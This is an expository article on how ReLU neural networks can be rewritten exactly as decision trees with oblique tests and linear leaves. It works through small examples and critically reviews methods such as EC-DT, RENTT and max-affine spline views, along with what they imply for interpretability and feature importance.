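# Neural networks as decision trees: what the equivalence shows about reading and changing them

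## Decision trees, ReLU networks and what it means for them to be equal

Decision trees and neural networks are two kinds of model that people fit to data in order to predict something, such as a price or a diagnosis. A decision tree is a sequence of yes/no tests that a person can follow, whereas a neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions in which hardly any single number has an obvious meaning. Yet many neural networks, including all those built with the common ReLU activation function, can be written as decision trees that give the same output for every input. This is possible because such a network applies a linear rule to each input, and a finite list of yes/no conditions determines which rule it applies.

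In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) offered this rewriting as a way to tackle the "black-box nature" of neural networks. Others accept the mathematics but doubt that it helps anyone. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "are" in Aytekin's title, which can mean at least three things.

### Decision trees

Suppose a letting agent wants to estimate a flat's monthly rent from its floor area and its distance from the city centre. A small decision tree might first test whether the floor area is above 60 square metres. If it isn't, the estimate is 700 euros. If it is, a second test checks whether the flat is more than 5 kilometres from the centre. The estimate is 900 euros if it is and 1,300 euros if it isn't. The tree has two tests and three end points, called leaves. For a flat of 80 square metres, 2 kilometres from the centre, the first test is true and the second is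 false, so the path ends at the leaf with 1,300 euros.

Larger trees work in the same way. Each internal node holds a test on the input, which Murthy (1998) calls a split in the survey *Automatic Construction of Decision Trees from Data*. Each outcome of the test leads to a different child node. An input starts at the top (the root) and moves down until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Programs normally grow such trees greedily from examples. The program scores the possible tests, keeps the one that best separates the examples, divides the examples by their outcomes on that test and repeats this on each part.

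Whoever designs a tree has to decide what a test may look like. The tests in the rent example are single-feature splits: each compares one input variable with a threshold, x_i > k. A multivariate or oblique split compares a weighted sum of variables with a threshold, as in "floor area minus 8 times the distance is above 20". In 1994, Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, wrote the general form as

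a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_d x_d + a_{d+1} > 0,

which turns back into a single-feature split when all the weights on the variables but one are zero. Geometrically, single-feature splits cut the space of inputs into rectangles (boxes, in higher dimensions) with sides parallel to the axes, and oblique splits cut it into polygons. Where the true boundary runs diagonally, a single-feature tree has to imitate it with a staircase of small steps, while an oblique tree needs one cut. The saving is partly an illusion, though. As Murthy and colleagues point out, an oblique tree with fewer leaves may still contain more information in total, because every test is more complicated.

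Oblique splits are also much harder to find. For n examples with d features, there are n·d distinct single-feature splits, which a program can try one by one, but as many as 2^d · C(n, d) oblique ones, where C(n, d) is the number of ways to pick d examples out of n. With 100 examples and 10 features, that is 1,000 single-feature splits and up to roughly 18 quadrillion oblique ones. This partly explains why, as Murthy notes, the popular trees have been single-feature trees. Decision trees are known for being readable largely because of these single-feature trees.

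The other decision concerns the leaves. In the rent example each leaf holds a constant. A tree of that kind computes a function made of flat terraces, one value per region. A leaf can instead hold a linear rule: for large flats near the centre, say, 500 euros plus 10 euros per square metre, which still gives 1,300 for the flat of 80 square metres but now gives 1,500 for one of 100. The difference matters for any comparison with neural networks. A finite tree with constant leaves can return only finitely many values, so it can never exactly match a network whose output rises smoothly with its input. Linear leaves remove this obstacle. (If the network only has to choose between two classes, one more test at the end of each path, on the sign of the linear rule, brings the leaves back to constants.)

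### ReLU networks and their linear regions

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results together with a fixed number called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the activation function

ReLU(z) = max(0, z),

which returns a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron is "on" when its sum is positive and "off" otherwise. Neurons stand in layers, each layer taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, and the last layer usually just forms weighted sums. Without activation functions the whole stack would collapse into a single linear formula, however many layers it had, so whatever a ReLU network can do beyond drawing straight lines comes from neurons switching on and off.

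For a given input, the list of which neurons are on and which are off is the activation pattern. Knowing the pattern makes the network easy to write down, because each ReLU then does nothing more than multiply its sum by 1 (on) or by 0 (off). Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, put these ones and zeros on the diagonal of a matrix A. Let W₀ be the matrix of weights into a single hidden layer and W₁ the matrix of weights out of it. The network's output for an input x is then

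W₁ A W₀ x,

and the product W₁ A W₀ is one matrix acting directly on the input, the effective matrix for that pattern. More layers make the product longer and change nothing else. Biases fit into the same notation if one adds a constant 1 to the list of inputs. (Strictly speaking a rule with a constant term is affine, but "linear" is the usual word.)

All the inputs with the same activation pattern share one effective matrix, and together they form a linear region. Once the states of the earlier neurons are known, a linear inequality in the input determines whether a neuron is on or off, so a region is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. Such a set is a convex polytope, a body with flat sides and no dents, so linear regions are also called polytopes. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) describes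 a ReLU network as a list of polytopes with one linear rule attached to each. The rules always agree where two polytopes meet, because ReLU has a kink at zero but no jump. A decision tree's rules don't have to agree at a boundary, and in the rent example the estimate jumps by at least 200 euros when the floor area passes 60 square metres.

Any activation function made of straight pieces, not just ReLU, gives a piecewise-linear network. Leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative sums by a small slope where ReLU returns zero. A finite set of linear rules can only approximate a network with a smooth activation function such as tanh.

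### A network with two neurons

Take the smallest network in which anything interesting happens. It has one input x, two neurons, and an output that is the sum of the two:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

Call the neuron that computes ReLU(x) neuron A and the one that computes ReLU(x − 1) neuron B. A is on when x is above 0, and B is on when x is above 1. Write a for the state of A and b for the state of B, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The output is then a·x + b·(x − 1), or

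(a + b)x − b.

This one formula contains the linear rule for every activation pattern. Two neurons with two states each allow four patterns:

| Neuron A | Neuron B | Inputs with this pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x at or below 0 | 0 |
| on | off | x above 0, up to 1 | x |
| on | on | x above 1 | 2x − 1 |
| off | on | none | x − 1, but never in use |

No input belongs in the last row, because it would have to be both at most 0 and greater than 1. The weights still define a rule for that case, x − 1. The graph of f therefore has three pieces. It is flat up to 0, rises with slope 1 from 0 to 1, and rises with slope 2 after that. An input of 0.5 gives 0.5, and an input of 3 gives 3 + 2 = 5, which is also 2·3 − 1.

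The root of the resulting tree tests whether x is above 0. If it isn't, that branch ends in a leaf with the output 0. If it is, a second test checks whether x is above 1, leading to a leaf with the rule 2x − 1 if so and a leaf with the rule x if not. The tree has two tests and three leaves, like the rent tree, but its leaves hold linear rules. A mechanical conversion would have put the test on neuron B under both answers to the test on neuron A, giving four leaves. Someone would then have had to notice that one was unreachable and remove it.

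Impossible patterns turn up in other small networks too. Sattelberg and colleagues built a network with two inputs, x and y, for a version of the XOR problem, in which the output should be high when exactly one of the inputs is high. Both of its neurons take the sum x + y, and one switches on at −1 and the other at 0. These thresholds divide the plane into three parallel diagonal bands. The fourth pattern is impossible because x + y cannot be both above 0 and below −1. The test "is x + y above 0?" involves both variables, so it is an oblique split, which a network with one input cannot show. In general, a neuron in the first layer combines all of its inputs, so the matching test in the tree does too.

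Aytekin gives a somewhat larger example, a network with four hidden neurons and leaky ReLU, trained to reproduce y = x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. Four neurons give 2⁴ = 16 leaves, but many of the paths are contradictory, such as those that require x to be both below −1.16 and at least 0.32. Removing these left 5 leaves. With a network this small, a reader can see from the tree that the network approximates the parabola with five straight segments. The break points are not symmetric around zero, although one might expect them to be in a good approximation to x².

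### Three meanings of "is a decision tree"

Work relating the two models is decades old and began with turning trees into networks. Murthy recounts that in 1990 Sethi described how to convert a decision tree that tests one feature at each node into a neural network and then retrain it. Sethi called the results entropy nets. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, went from network to tree with a program named TREPAN, but their tree only approximated the network.

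TREPAN distils a trained network into a decision tree that approximates it. It generates inputs, looks up the network's answers, and grows a tree that reproduces those answers as well as it can within a size limit, which was 15 internal nodes in the experiments. Craven and Shavlik measured success by fidelity, the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same class. On four data sets, fidelity ranged from 85.7% (recognising promoters, a kind of DNA sequence) to 95.9% (predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes). On all four, TREPAN's trees predicted better than trees that a standard program had grown directly from the data. For heart disease, they were 81.8% correct, compared with 71.0% for the standard program's trees and 84.5% for the network. But at a fidelity of 85.7%, the tree and the network disagree on one test example in seven, and fidelity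 on a test set doesn't guarantee the same fidelity on different kinds of input.

The two-neuron tree meets a stricter standard. It gives the same output as f for every number, including numbers that no data set contains. This is called functional equivalence. Aytekin claims it for the general case: "The representation is equivalence and not an approximation". Monke and colleagues likewise distinguish transforming a network into a tree from training a surrogate tree to approximate it. Functional equivalence has to be proved, and a single input for which the outputs differ would refute it.

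Neither relation settles whether the tree describes the steps the network goes through. For x = −2, the tree performs one test and stops, while the network computes both sums, −2 and −3, sets both to zero and adds the zeros. Neither neuron comes before the other, and a tree that tests x > 1 at the root and x > 0 below it would have the same three leaves and compute the same function. The original tree is also equivalent to a different network, which first computes h = ReLU(x) and then returns h + ReLU(h − 1). This network gives the same output as f for every x, but its neurons do work in sequence, since the later one takes the earlier one's output as its input. Still, the tests are not arbitrary. "Is x above 1?" is exactly the condition under which neuron B is on, which anyone can check by inspecting the network. People disagree about how much of a mechanism this amounts to.

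Like neural networks, decision trees can compute the same function with different inner structures. In *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) constructed two decision trees of different shape that compute exactly the same function of two variables. They then applied TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm that divides the credit for a prediction among the input variables. For a sizeable share of inputs, the version of TreeSHAP that uses the tree's own splits ranked a different variable as most important in each tree. A method that depends only on inputs and outputs gave both trees the same ranking. Since two equivalent trees can receive different explanations, the equivalence of a tree and a network is weak grounds for applying an explanation of one to the other.

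For any particular network, we can ask whether the tree accurately describes only its outputs or also how it computes them. We can also ask whether a person could read the tree if the network had thousands or billions of neurons instead of the two in the example. Finally, we can ask whether knowing the tree helps someone correct a trained network or teach it something new.

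## The case that every such network is a decision tree

Aytekin means the "are" in his title literally. His procedure converts the weights of a network with piecewise-linear activations into a tree, without training data or any fitting. The two-neuron tree came from the same idea, but that network had only one hidden layer. The main difficulty starts with the second layer, where neurons take their inputs from other neurons, while a test in a decision tree has to be about the original input, such as a flat's floor area. The procedure therefore rewrites the condition for every deep neuron in terms of the raw input.

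### From layers to tests

The procedure starts by replacing each activation function with its slope for the neuron's current state, which for ReLU is 1 or 0. As with a single hidden layer, the slopes go on the diagonal of a matrix, A₁ for the first layer and A₂ for the second. A network with two hidden layers then computes

W₂ A₂ W₁ A₁ W₀ x.

Next, we multiply the matrices together from the input side. W₀x gives the sums of the first-layer neurons, and W₁A₁W₀x gives the sums of the second-layer neurons. W₁A₁W₀ is a single matrix acting on x, and each of its rows contains the weights of one second-layer neuron on the raw input. This matrix depends on A₁, so we can only write it down once we know which first-layer neurons are on.

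The root of the tree tests whether the first neuron's sum is above zero. Both branches then test the second neuron, and so on through the first layer. Each resulting branch has a complete list of first-layer states and therefore its own A₁. We compute the effective matrix for that branch, use its rows as the tests for the second-layer neurons, and repeat this for each remaining hidden layer. With two hidden layers, the leaf's linear rule is the full product, W₂A₂W₁A₁W₀.

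Consider a network with two inputs, x and y. Its first layer has neuron A, which computes ReLU(x + y), and neuron B, which computes ReLU(x − y). Its second layer has a single neuron C, which adds A's output to twice B's output, subtracts 3 and applies ReLU. The output of C is the output of the network. Depending on the states of A and B, the test for C is one of these:

| Neuron A | Neuron B | Test for neuron C |
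|---|---|---|
| on | on | 3x − y > 3 |
| on | off | x + y > 3 |
| off | on | 2x − 2y > 3 |
| off | off | 0 > 3, never true |

For the input x = 2, y = 1, both first-layer sums are positive (3 and 1), so the first row applies. Since 3·2 − 1 = 5 is above 3, C is on, and the leaf's rule 3x − y − 3 gives 2. The network gives the same output, 3 + 2·1 − 3 = 2. Neuron C has one set of weights in the network, but the tree has four nodes for it, each with a different test, because the tree has a separate branch for each on/off combination of the two first-layer neurons.

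The tree has one level of tests for each hidden neuron, so its depth d is the total number of hidden neurons, and it has 2^d leaves. In the example, d is 3, which gives 8 leaves, one of which no input can reach. If the activation function has k straight pieces instead of two, each test has k outcomes and the tree has k^d leaves. Aytekin acknowledges that a first layer of 64 neurons already gives at least 2^64 branches, about 18 quintillion. He suggests removing contradictory paths, which never changes an output, and also removing paths that no training data take, if the application allows it. Removing paths of the second kind leaves the tree without an answer for some possible inputs.

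Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, proved that for every feedforward ReLU network there is a multivariate regression tree that gives the same output for every input. They regard such trees as white-box models and write that computing one allows us to "fully comprehend the global behaviour of the network", though they also say that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge. The proof establishes that the tree exists, but it does not support the further claim that computing the tree lets us comprehend the network.

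### Aytekin's two small trees

The network for y = x², whose tree shrank from 16 leaves to 5, is the more readable of Aytekin's examples. The tree shows the break points and also what the network does outside its training range of −2.5 to 2.5. The outermost leaves have no outer limit, so their straight lines go on forever. A line that leaves the training range at about 6.25 with a slope of at most 5 or so reaches at most about 44 at x = 10, where the true square is 100. Running the network on x = 10 would also reveal this error, but the tree makes it obvious without running the network.

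His other example is a classifier for the half-moon data, a standard exercise in which points from two classes form interlocking crescents in the plane. The input has two coordinates, so the tests are oblique and the leaves correspond to polygons, each with one class. The whole result is still small enough to draw on a sheet of paper.

Aytekin also compared how many numbers the trees and networks store and how many operations they need. For y = x², the tree stores 14 numbers (four thresholds, plus a slope and a constant for each of the five leaves) and the network stores 13. To process one input, the tree needs 2.6 comparisons on average and two arithmetic operations, while the network needs 4 comparisons and 16 operations. The half-moon tree stores 39 numbers and needs 4.1 comparisons per input, while the network stores 15 numbers and needs 5 comparisons.

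The tree saves arithmetic by following a single path, but only if the input is small. Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs and layers of 10 neurons. Its second layer needs 10 × 10 = 100 multiplications, because it works on the 10 numbers from the first layer. The matching tests in the tree work on the raw input, so they need 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 multiplications.

Aytekin's wording became more careful within two weeks. The abstract of the first version, from 11 October 2022, called neural networks "interpretable by design". The abstract of the third version, from 25 October, omits that phrase and claims computational advantages only "for small networks".

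### Convolutions, skip connections and recurrence

The construction works for any network that becomes linear once we fix the state of every switch. Many designs besides plain layers meet this condition.

A convolutional network slides a small filter over an image and applies the same weights at every position. Each position acts as a separate neuron, so the filter can be written as one large matrix, mostly zeros. The rest of the procedure is the same. Each filter needs a test at every position, so eight filters of 3 × 3 pixels on a 28 × 28 image require 8 × 26 × 26 = 5,408 tests in the first layer alone. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a small window, is also a switch. In a window of four values, six pairwise comparisons determine which is largest.

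Skip connections add a layer's input to its output. This adds a term to the product that forms the effective matrix, but the result is still one matrix. Aytekin covers these as well as recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and feed their own state back in. A recurrent network is converted by writing out a copy of it for every time step. Each neuron then needs one test per step, so a network of 10 neurons reading a sequence of 50 items becomes a tree of depth 500.

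Villani and McBurney extend the linear rules to graph convolutional networks, in which each point of a graph combines its neighbours' values, and to networks that work on larger arrays of numbers (tensors). They also found that the rules don't extend to designs that multiply the outputs of two layers, as the LSTM, a popular recurrent network, does to control what it stores. Even if both factors are linear within a region, their product is not; for example, (2x + 1)(x − 3) is 2x² − 5x − 3. One can still build a tree with such formulas in its leaves, but its rules are no longer linear, and the tests that follow may not be either. Smooth activation functions are a separate problem because they don't have a finite number of slopes.

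### EC-DT and its ten-neuron networks

Aytekin's paper cites an earlier algorithm for exact conversion, the Exact-Convertible Decision Tree (EC-DT), which Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass introduced for ReLU classifiers in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020). The algorithm goes through the network layer by layer and, for each neuron, splits every existing branch in two. It then turns each path into a rule, which is a list of linear inequalities with a conclusion, and discards rules whose inequalities contradict each other. The paper's example is a network for XOR, where one of the four cases is again impossible.

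Their experiments used 20 problems, including classification of physics data and control of a simulated sheepdog. The networks had two hidden layers of five neurons each, so a full tree could have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. Far fewer rules remained, with averages ranging from about 10 for a thyroid data set to 282 for one of the sheepdog's two tasks. EC-DT's output matched the network's on every test example in all 20 problems, as an exact conversion should.

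For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues used a standard program called C5 to train ordinary single-feature trees to imitate the same networks. On the sheepdog's tasks, the C5 trees needed 791 and 1,098 leaves, three to four times as many rules as EC-DT, and still reached only 94% and 93% fidelity. They needed so many because the network's boundaries run diagonally through the input space, and a single-feature tree has to approximate a diagonal with many small steps. The exact tree had less of an advantage on a data set about locating a user from wifi signals. Both methods needed about 14 rules, and the C5 trees agreed with the networks 98.75% of the time. But a C5 rule contained about three conditions on single features, while an EC-DT rule contained nine conditions on weighted sums of the features.

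Discarding impossible rules shortened EC-DT's list of rules, but across all the problems the remaining rules still had between 9 and 11 conditions each, roughly one per hidden neuron. In the same paper, Nguyen and colleagues offer Extended C-Net as a compromise. It trains a C5 tree on the outputs of the last hidden layer and translates the tree's tests back into conditions on the input. For the physics data, this cut the number of rules from 110 to 43 but lowered fidelity from 100% to 87%. They admit that the tree from a direct translation grows exponentially with the network, and EC-DT has to build that tree before it can discard any rules.

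### RENTT builds only the branches that data reach

Monke and colleagues designed their algorithm, RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), to avoid building the full tree. RENTT first runs the available data through the network and records which neurons are on for each example. Then, layer by layer, it collects the distinct activation patterns and computes one effective matrix for each. It adds nodes only for those patterns, so it never builds a branch that no example takes. Each node also stores the examples that pass through it.

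This limits the size of the tree. With N examples, the tree has at most N different paths, however many neurons the network has, and so at most about N nodes on each level. The largest network that Monke and colleagues converted had 64 and 32 hidden neurons and predicted the type of forest on patches of land from 54 features. Its full tree would have 2⁹⁶ leaves, a 29-digit number. RENTT built a smaller tree, with 7,638,684 nodes, from a data set of 581,012 examples. For smaller networks, with 8 and 4 hidden neurons, the trees had between 39 and 398 nodes.

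The tree with 39 nodes represents a network trained on the absolute value function, |x|, which a person would write as a tree with one test and two leaves. The tree for a network trained on a linear function of three inputs has 48 nodes, though the function needs no tests. Both networks had learned their functions almost perfectly. The extra nodes reflect how the networks happen to represent the functions, including neurons that switch without visibly changing the output.

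Monke and colleagues compared the cost of RENTT with that of EC-DT on three small data sets, using a workstation with 96 gigabytes of memory. EC-DT soon became too expensive to run. They therefore fitted curves of the form a·x^b to the measurements, where x is the number of hidden neurons, and extended the curves to 10,000 neurons:

| | EC-DT | RENTT |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted growth of running time | x^18.9 to x^19.0 | x^1.3 to x^1.5 |
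| Fitted growth of memory | x^8.6 to x^8.7 | x^1.7 to x^1.9 |
| Time for 10,000 neurons (extrapolated) | over 10⁵⁷ seconds | 3 to 30 minutes |
| Memory for 10,000 neurons (extrapolated) | 2 to 4 × 10²³ gigabytes | 31 to 630 gigabytes |

The last two rows are projections for both RENTT and EC-DT. A power of x is the wrong kind of curve for EC-DT, because the full tree doubles in size with every added neuron. Since 2 to the power of 10,000 has more than 3,000 digits, 10⁵⁷ seconds is far too low. The RENTT projection is based on three data sets with only 150, 768 and 1,728 examples, and the number of examples limits the number of branches. A network with 10,000 neurons would normally come with far more data, so its tree could have more branches. The comparison does show, as expected, that building only the visited branches is much faster than building all of them.

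Building the tree only from activation patterns seen in the data can also make it inexact. Suppose we built the two-neuron tree from examples between 0.5 and 3. No example would have both neurons off, so the tree would have no leaf for x = −2, although the network returns 0 there. Monke and colleagues say that inputs with unseen activation patterns have no path in the pruned tree. We can add the path when such an input arrives, but this requires the original network, so we must keep it. Removing only impossible patterns would keep the tree exact but take much more computation.

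Only the full tree, not the pruned one, is functionally equivalent to the network. The reported results don't test this difference. Monke and colleagues found identical accuracy for trees and networks, but they had used both the training and the test data to decide which branches to keep, so every test example was certain to have a path through the tree. The results therefore don't show how often new inputs would lack a path, which matters to anyone who wants to use the tree in place of the network.

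### Whether a leaf's coefficient is the "ground truth"

Since the trees are hard to read, Monke and colleagues summarise them as feature importances, which measure how much each input variable matters. They call their version RENTT-FI and present its results as the ground truth for judging other methods. For a single input, RENTT-FI computes two numbers per feature from the leaf that the input reaches. The feature effect is the feature's coefficient in the leaf's linear rule, and the feature contribution is that coefficient times the feature's value. The contributions and the rule's constant add up to the output.

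In the two-neuron network, the input x = 3 falls into the leaf with the rule 2x − 1. The effect of x is 2, its contribution is 6 and the constant is −1, so the output is 5. The effect is the exact rate at which the output changes when x changes slightly. This rate is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which the usual software for training networks can compute for any single input without a tree.

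The coefficient and the contribution don't always show how a larger change in x affects the output. If x falls from 3 to 0, the output falls by 5, from 5 to 0, but the contribution is 6. The rule 2x − 1 stops applying at x = 1, and the coefficient gives no information about the output below that point. For an input just below 0, the coefficient and the contribution are both 0, yet raising x by 1 would raise the output by almost 1. In a classifier, the coefficient also describes the score before the last activation function turns it into a probability. With the common sigmoid function, a large increase in the score from 5 to 8 raises the probability only from 99.3% to just under 100%.

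The contribution has the further oddity that it depends on where a scale starts. A temperature of 20 degrees Celsius is also 68 degrees Fahrenheit. If we rewrite a linear rule from one scale to the other, it gives the same outputs, but part of the temperature's contribution moves into the constant. SHAP, a widely used family of methods that includes TreeSHAP, avoids this by measuring each feature against a baseline, such as its average value. Villani and McBurney worked out how the two are related. If the input, the baseline and all the mixtures of them that SHAP considers lie in the same linear region, the SHAP value of a feature is

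coefficient × (value − baseline value).

The rule for large flats near the centre sets the rent at 500 euros plus 10 euros per square metre. For a flat of 80 square metres, floor area contributes 800 euros to the rent. With a baseline of 70 square metres, the SHAP value of floor area is 100 euros, which is how much more the flat costs than one of 70 square metres. Both numbers are correct, and both come from the same exact coefficient.

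Monke and colleagues compared RENTT-FI with SHAP, BreakDown and LIME. BreakDown sets the features to their actual values one after another and records how the average prediction changes. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs around an input. On the absolute value function, SHAP and BreakDown matched RENTT-FI except for a constant shift of 0.5, which came from their baseline. LIME's values formed plateaus that depended on its settings.

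On real data the gaps were much larger. RENTT-FI's values differed from those of the other three methods by 153% to 549% of the values' typical size in regression tasks, and by about 1,700% to 10,400% in classification tasks. The other three methods' values were much closer to one another. Monke and colleagues conclude that existing methods fail to capture the true importances. But the methods estimate different quantities, so some of the disagreement would remain even if each method worked perfectly.

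Their linear test function, 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, illustrates this well. RENTT-FI correctly recovered an effect of 4 for x₁. Shapley effects, a method that scores features over the whole data set, gave 0.057 for x₁ and 0.0034 for x₂. Monke and colleagues count this as a severe underestimate and a distortion of the ratio between the features. But Shapley effects divide up the variance of the output, and variance grows with the square of a coefficient. If the two features vary equally, coefficients of 4 and 1 should give a ratio of 16 to 1. The reported scores have a ratio of about 17 to 1, so the method seems to have measured the features' relative contributions to the variance quite accurately.

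The way RENTT-FI moves from single inputs to the whole network is also debatable. It averages the contributions within each region and then averages over the regions, so a region with one example counts as much as a region with ten thousand. This is defensible as a description of the network's pieces, but it is a poor guide to what usually drives the predictions.

Another experiment applied the older methods to both the network and its tree, because equivalent models should receive the same explanation. For BreakDown, the two sets of values usually differed by less than 5% in regression but by more than 200% on several classification tasks. Monke and colleagues take this as evidence against the methods, but the difference may instead come from pruning. The pruned tree only has to match the network on the patterns in the data, while SHAP, LIME and BreakDown all feed a model artificial inputs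 in which some features have changed. The tree and the network may differ on those inputs. Random sampling and very small average importances could also add to the discrepancy. The test would have to be repeated with a full tree before the methods could be blamed.

Unlike a gradient for a single input, the tree shows which regions contain hardly any data, because every node has a record of its examples. A user can then treat predictions in those regions with more suspicion. Monke and colleagues propose using this to find parts of a network that need more training examples. They also suggest searching the linear rules for the smallest change to an input that would alter a decision, but leave this for future work. Although their mathematics covers convolutional and recurrent networks, their program so far handles only fully connected ones.

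They judge the trees "too complex to understand" without further simplification, because the tests combine many features. But Carbonnel, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Multivariate Decision Trees*, report that trees with such multivariate tests can be more compact than ordinary ones and remain accurate and explainable. They also point out that people who call decision trees interpretable tacitly assume that the trees are shallow and that a few features explain each decision. The tree for the forest network is far from meeting that assumption, since a single path can contain 96 tests with 54 weights each, or 5,184 weights, before the linear rule in the leaf.

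## The case for describing the regions without the tree

Paths in the forest network's tree can contain 96 tests because a tree has to test the neurons one at a time. The network doesn't have to do this, since all the neurons in a layer receive the same inputs and none depends on another's output. One can therefore accept that the linear regions and their rules are real, because they follow from the weights, and still regard the tree as one of many ways to list them. Several lines of research describe the regions without a tree.

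### The order of the tests

In the network with neurons A, B and C, only the test for C must come last. The tests for A and B can swap places without changing the regions or their linear rules, just as in the two-neuron tree. The tests for a layer of n neurons can be arranged in n! orders. The EC-DT networks had two hidden layers of five neurons each, so each network matches at least 120 × 120 = 14,400 full trees, and many more if the order can differ between branches.

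One proof in Lee and Jaakkola's *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (2019) relies on this freedom to order the neurons within a layer. To turn a network into a tree, they first rewrite each layer of N neurons as N layers of one neuron each, with no connections among the N. The tree then follows the new layers from first to last, and the proof works whichever neuron of the old layer comes first.

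The order of the tests does affect path length after pruning. For the two-neuron network, a tree that starts with "is x above 0?" needs one test for x = −2 and two for x = 3. A tree that starts with "is x above 1?" needs two tests for x = −2 and one for x = 3. Aytekin's average of 2.6 comparisons therefore applies to one order of the tests, and another order may give a different average.

A reader is also likely to conclude that the root of a converted tree is the most useful single question, because that is true of the trees people are used to, which are grown greedily from data. In a converted tree, the root is the neuron that comes first in the file. Someone could choose a more helpful order, such as starting with the neuron that divides the data most evenly, but the network's weights don't single out that order.

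### Each layer as a set of maxima

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, describe networks without any sequence of tests. They start from splines, which are functions put together from simple pieces. To write down a spline with linear pieces, one normally needs a list of regions and a list of rules, one rule per region. Balestriero and Baraniuk use a special kind, the max-affine spline, for which the rules are enough:

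s(x) = max over r = 1, …, R of (a_r · x + b_r).

Each a_r · x is a weighted sum of the inputs, and b_r is a constant. To find s(x), we compute all R rules and keep the largest result. A rule's region is wherever its result is the largest, so the boundaries adjust automatically when the rules change.

A ReLU neuron is a maximum of two rules, max(0, w · x + b). Max pooling over a window of four values is a maximum of four rules, where a tree has to compare the values in pairs. A layer with K neurons consists of K such maxima side by side:

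z_k = max over r of (a_{k,r} · x + b_{k,r}), for k = 1, …, K.

Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that a network is a composition of these maxima, with one set per layer, if it is built from fully connected or convolutional layers, ReLU or similar activation functions, and the usual kinds of pooling.

The two-neuron network becomes remarkably short in this form:

f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) = max(0, x, 2x − 1).

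The three terms are the rules in the three leaves of its tree. For x = 3 they give 0, 3 and 5, so the output is 5. The impossible pattern, with neuron A off and neuron B on, had the rule x − 1. Adding this rule to the list would not change the output, because x − 1 is always smaller than x. Nobody has to find and remove the impossible case or choose an order. The network with neurons A, B and C, whose full tree has eight leaves, becomes max(0, 3x − y − 3, x + y − 3, 2x − 2y − 3). For x = 2 and y = 1, this is max(0, 2, 0, −1) = 2, as before.

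Both example networks can be written as a single set of maxima because neither has a negative weight after its first layer. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) does have one, and its output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. Its three linear rules are 0, x and 1, but their maximum at x = 0.5 is 1, while the network returns 0.5. A maximum of linear rules can only bend upwards, and this function bends downwards at x = 1. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that a network is a single set of maxima if it has no negative weights after the first layer and its activation functions never decrease. Trained networks normally have many negative weights, so we have to work through a chain of maxima layer by layer.

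Working through that chain is almost the same as running the network. Like the network, the formula stays short because each neuron's weights appear in it once, and by itself it gives a reader little beyond the weights. It is useful mainly for the tools that come with it. In an image classifier, the effective matrix has one row per class, and the score for a class is the product of its row with the image, plus a constant. Balestriero and Baraniuk treat each row as a template that the network compares with the image, with a different set of templates in every region. They report that a training penalty that pushes the templates to be orthogonal improved accuracy on three standard image data sets. They also propose measuring how similar two images are by the regions they fall into.

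Later work in this tradition treats the regions geometrically. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) describes a network as a tiling of its input space, and *SplineCam* (2023) presents a way to draw the tiles and the decision boundary exactly. Unlike a decision tree, such a drawing has no root or first test.

### One set of weights for many branches

In the tree for A, B and C, neuron C has four tests, one of which no input can pass. The other three are 3x − y > 3, x + y > 3 and 2x − 2y > 3. The expressions 3x − y and x + y differ by 2(x − y), which is twice the sum that neuron B computes, and 3x − y and 2x − 2y differ by x + y, the sum that neuron A computes. Lee and Jaakkola prove that this always happens. If two paths differ only in the answer for one earlier neuron, their tests for a later neuron differ only by a multiple of the earlier neuron's weights (and bias). A diagram with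 separate numbers in every node doesn't show this relationship. It also doesn't show that changing one neuron's weights alters tests in many branches at once.

To study the connection, Lee and Jaakkola designed locally constant networks, which compute exactly what ordinary oblique trees compute, including the constant leaves. Such a network runs a ReLU network on the input, ignores its output and looks up the activation pattern in a table that gives the answer. The rent tree can be written this way. One neuron computes ReLU(floor area − 60) and another computes ReLU(distance − 5). The table gives 700 euros whenever the first neuron is off, 900 if both are on, and 1,300 if only the first is on.

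The equivalence between locally constant networks and decision trees has been proved in both directions. A locally constant network with M neurons becomes a tree of depth M with 2^M leaves, by the same layer-by-layer reasoning as in Aytekin's construction. A tree of depth T has at most 2^T − 1 tests, so a network with one hidden layer can use one neuron for each test and a lookup table to pick the right leaf.

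The two kinds of model can therefore compute the same functions, but often at very different sizes. M neurons can represent 2^M leaves only if the tree's tests are related in the way C's tests are. Twelve neurons reading 2,048 features need about 25,000 numbers for all their tests, while a tree of depth 12 with 4,095 unrelated tests needs about 8.4 million. Most trees of depth 12 have no twelve-neuron counterpart, and the construction in the proof turns each of them into a network with 4,095 neurons.

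Gradient descent needs small changes in the weights to cause small changes in the output, so it cannot train a table of answers, where the output jumps from one entry to the next. In practice, Lee and Jaakkola replace the table with a second network, which receives the derivatives of the neurons' outputs with respect to the input. These derivatives change only at the boundaries between regions, so they carry the same information as the activation pattern. Training begins with a smooth version of ReLU and gradually moves to ReLU itself.

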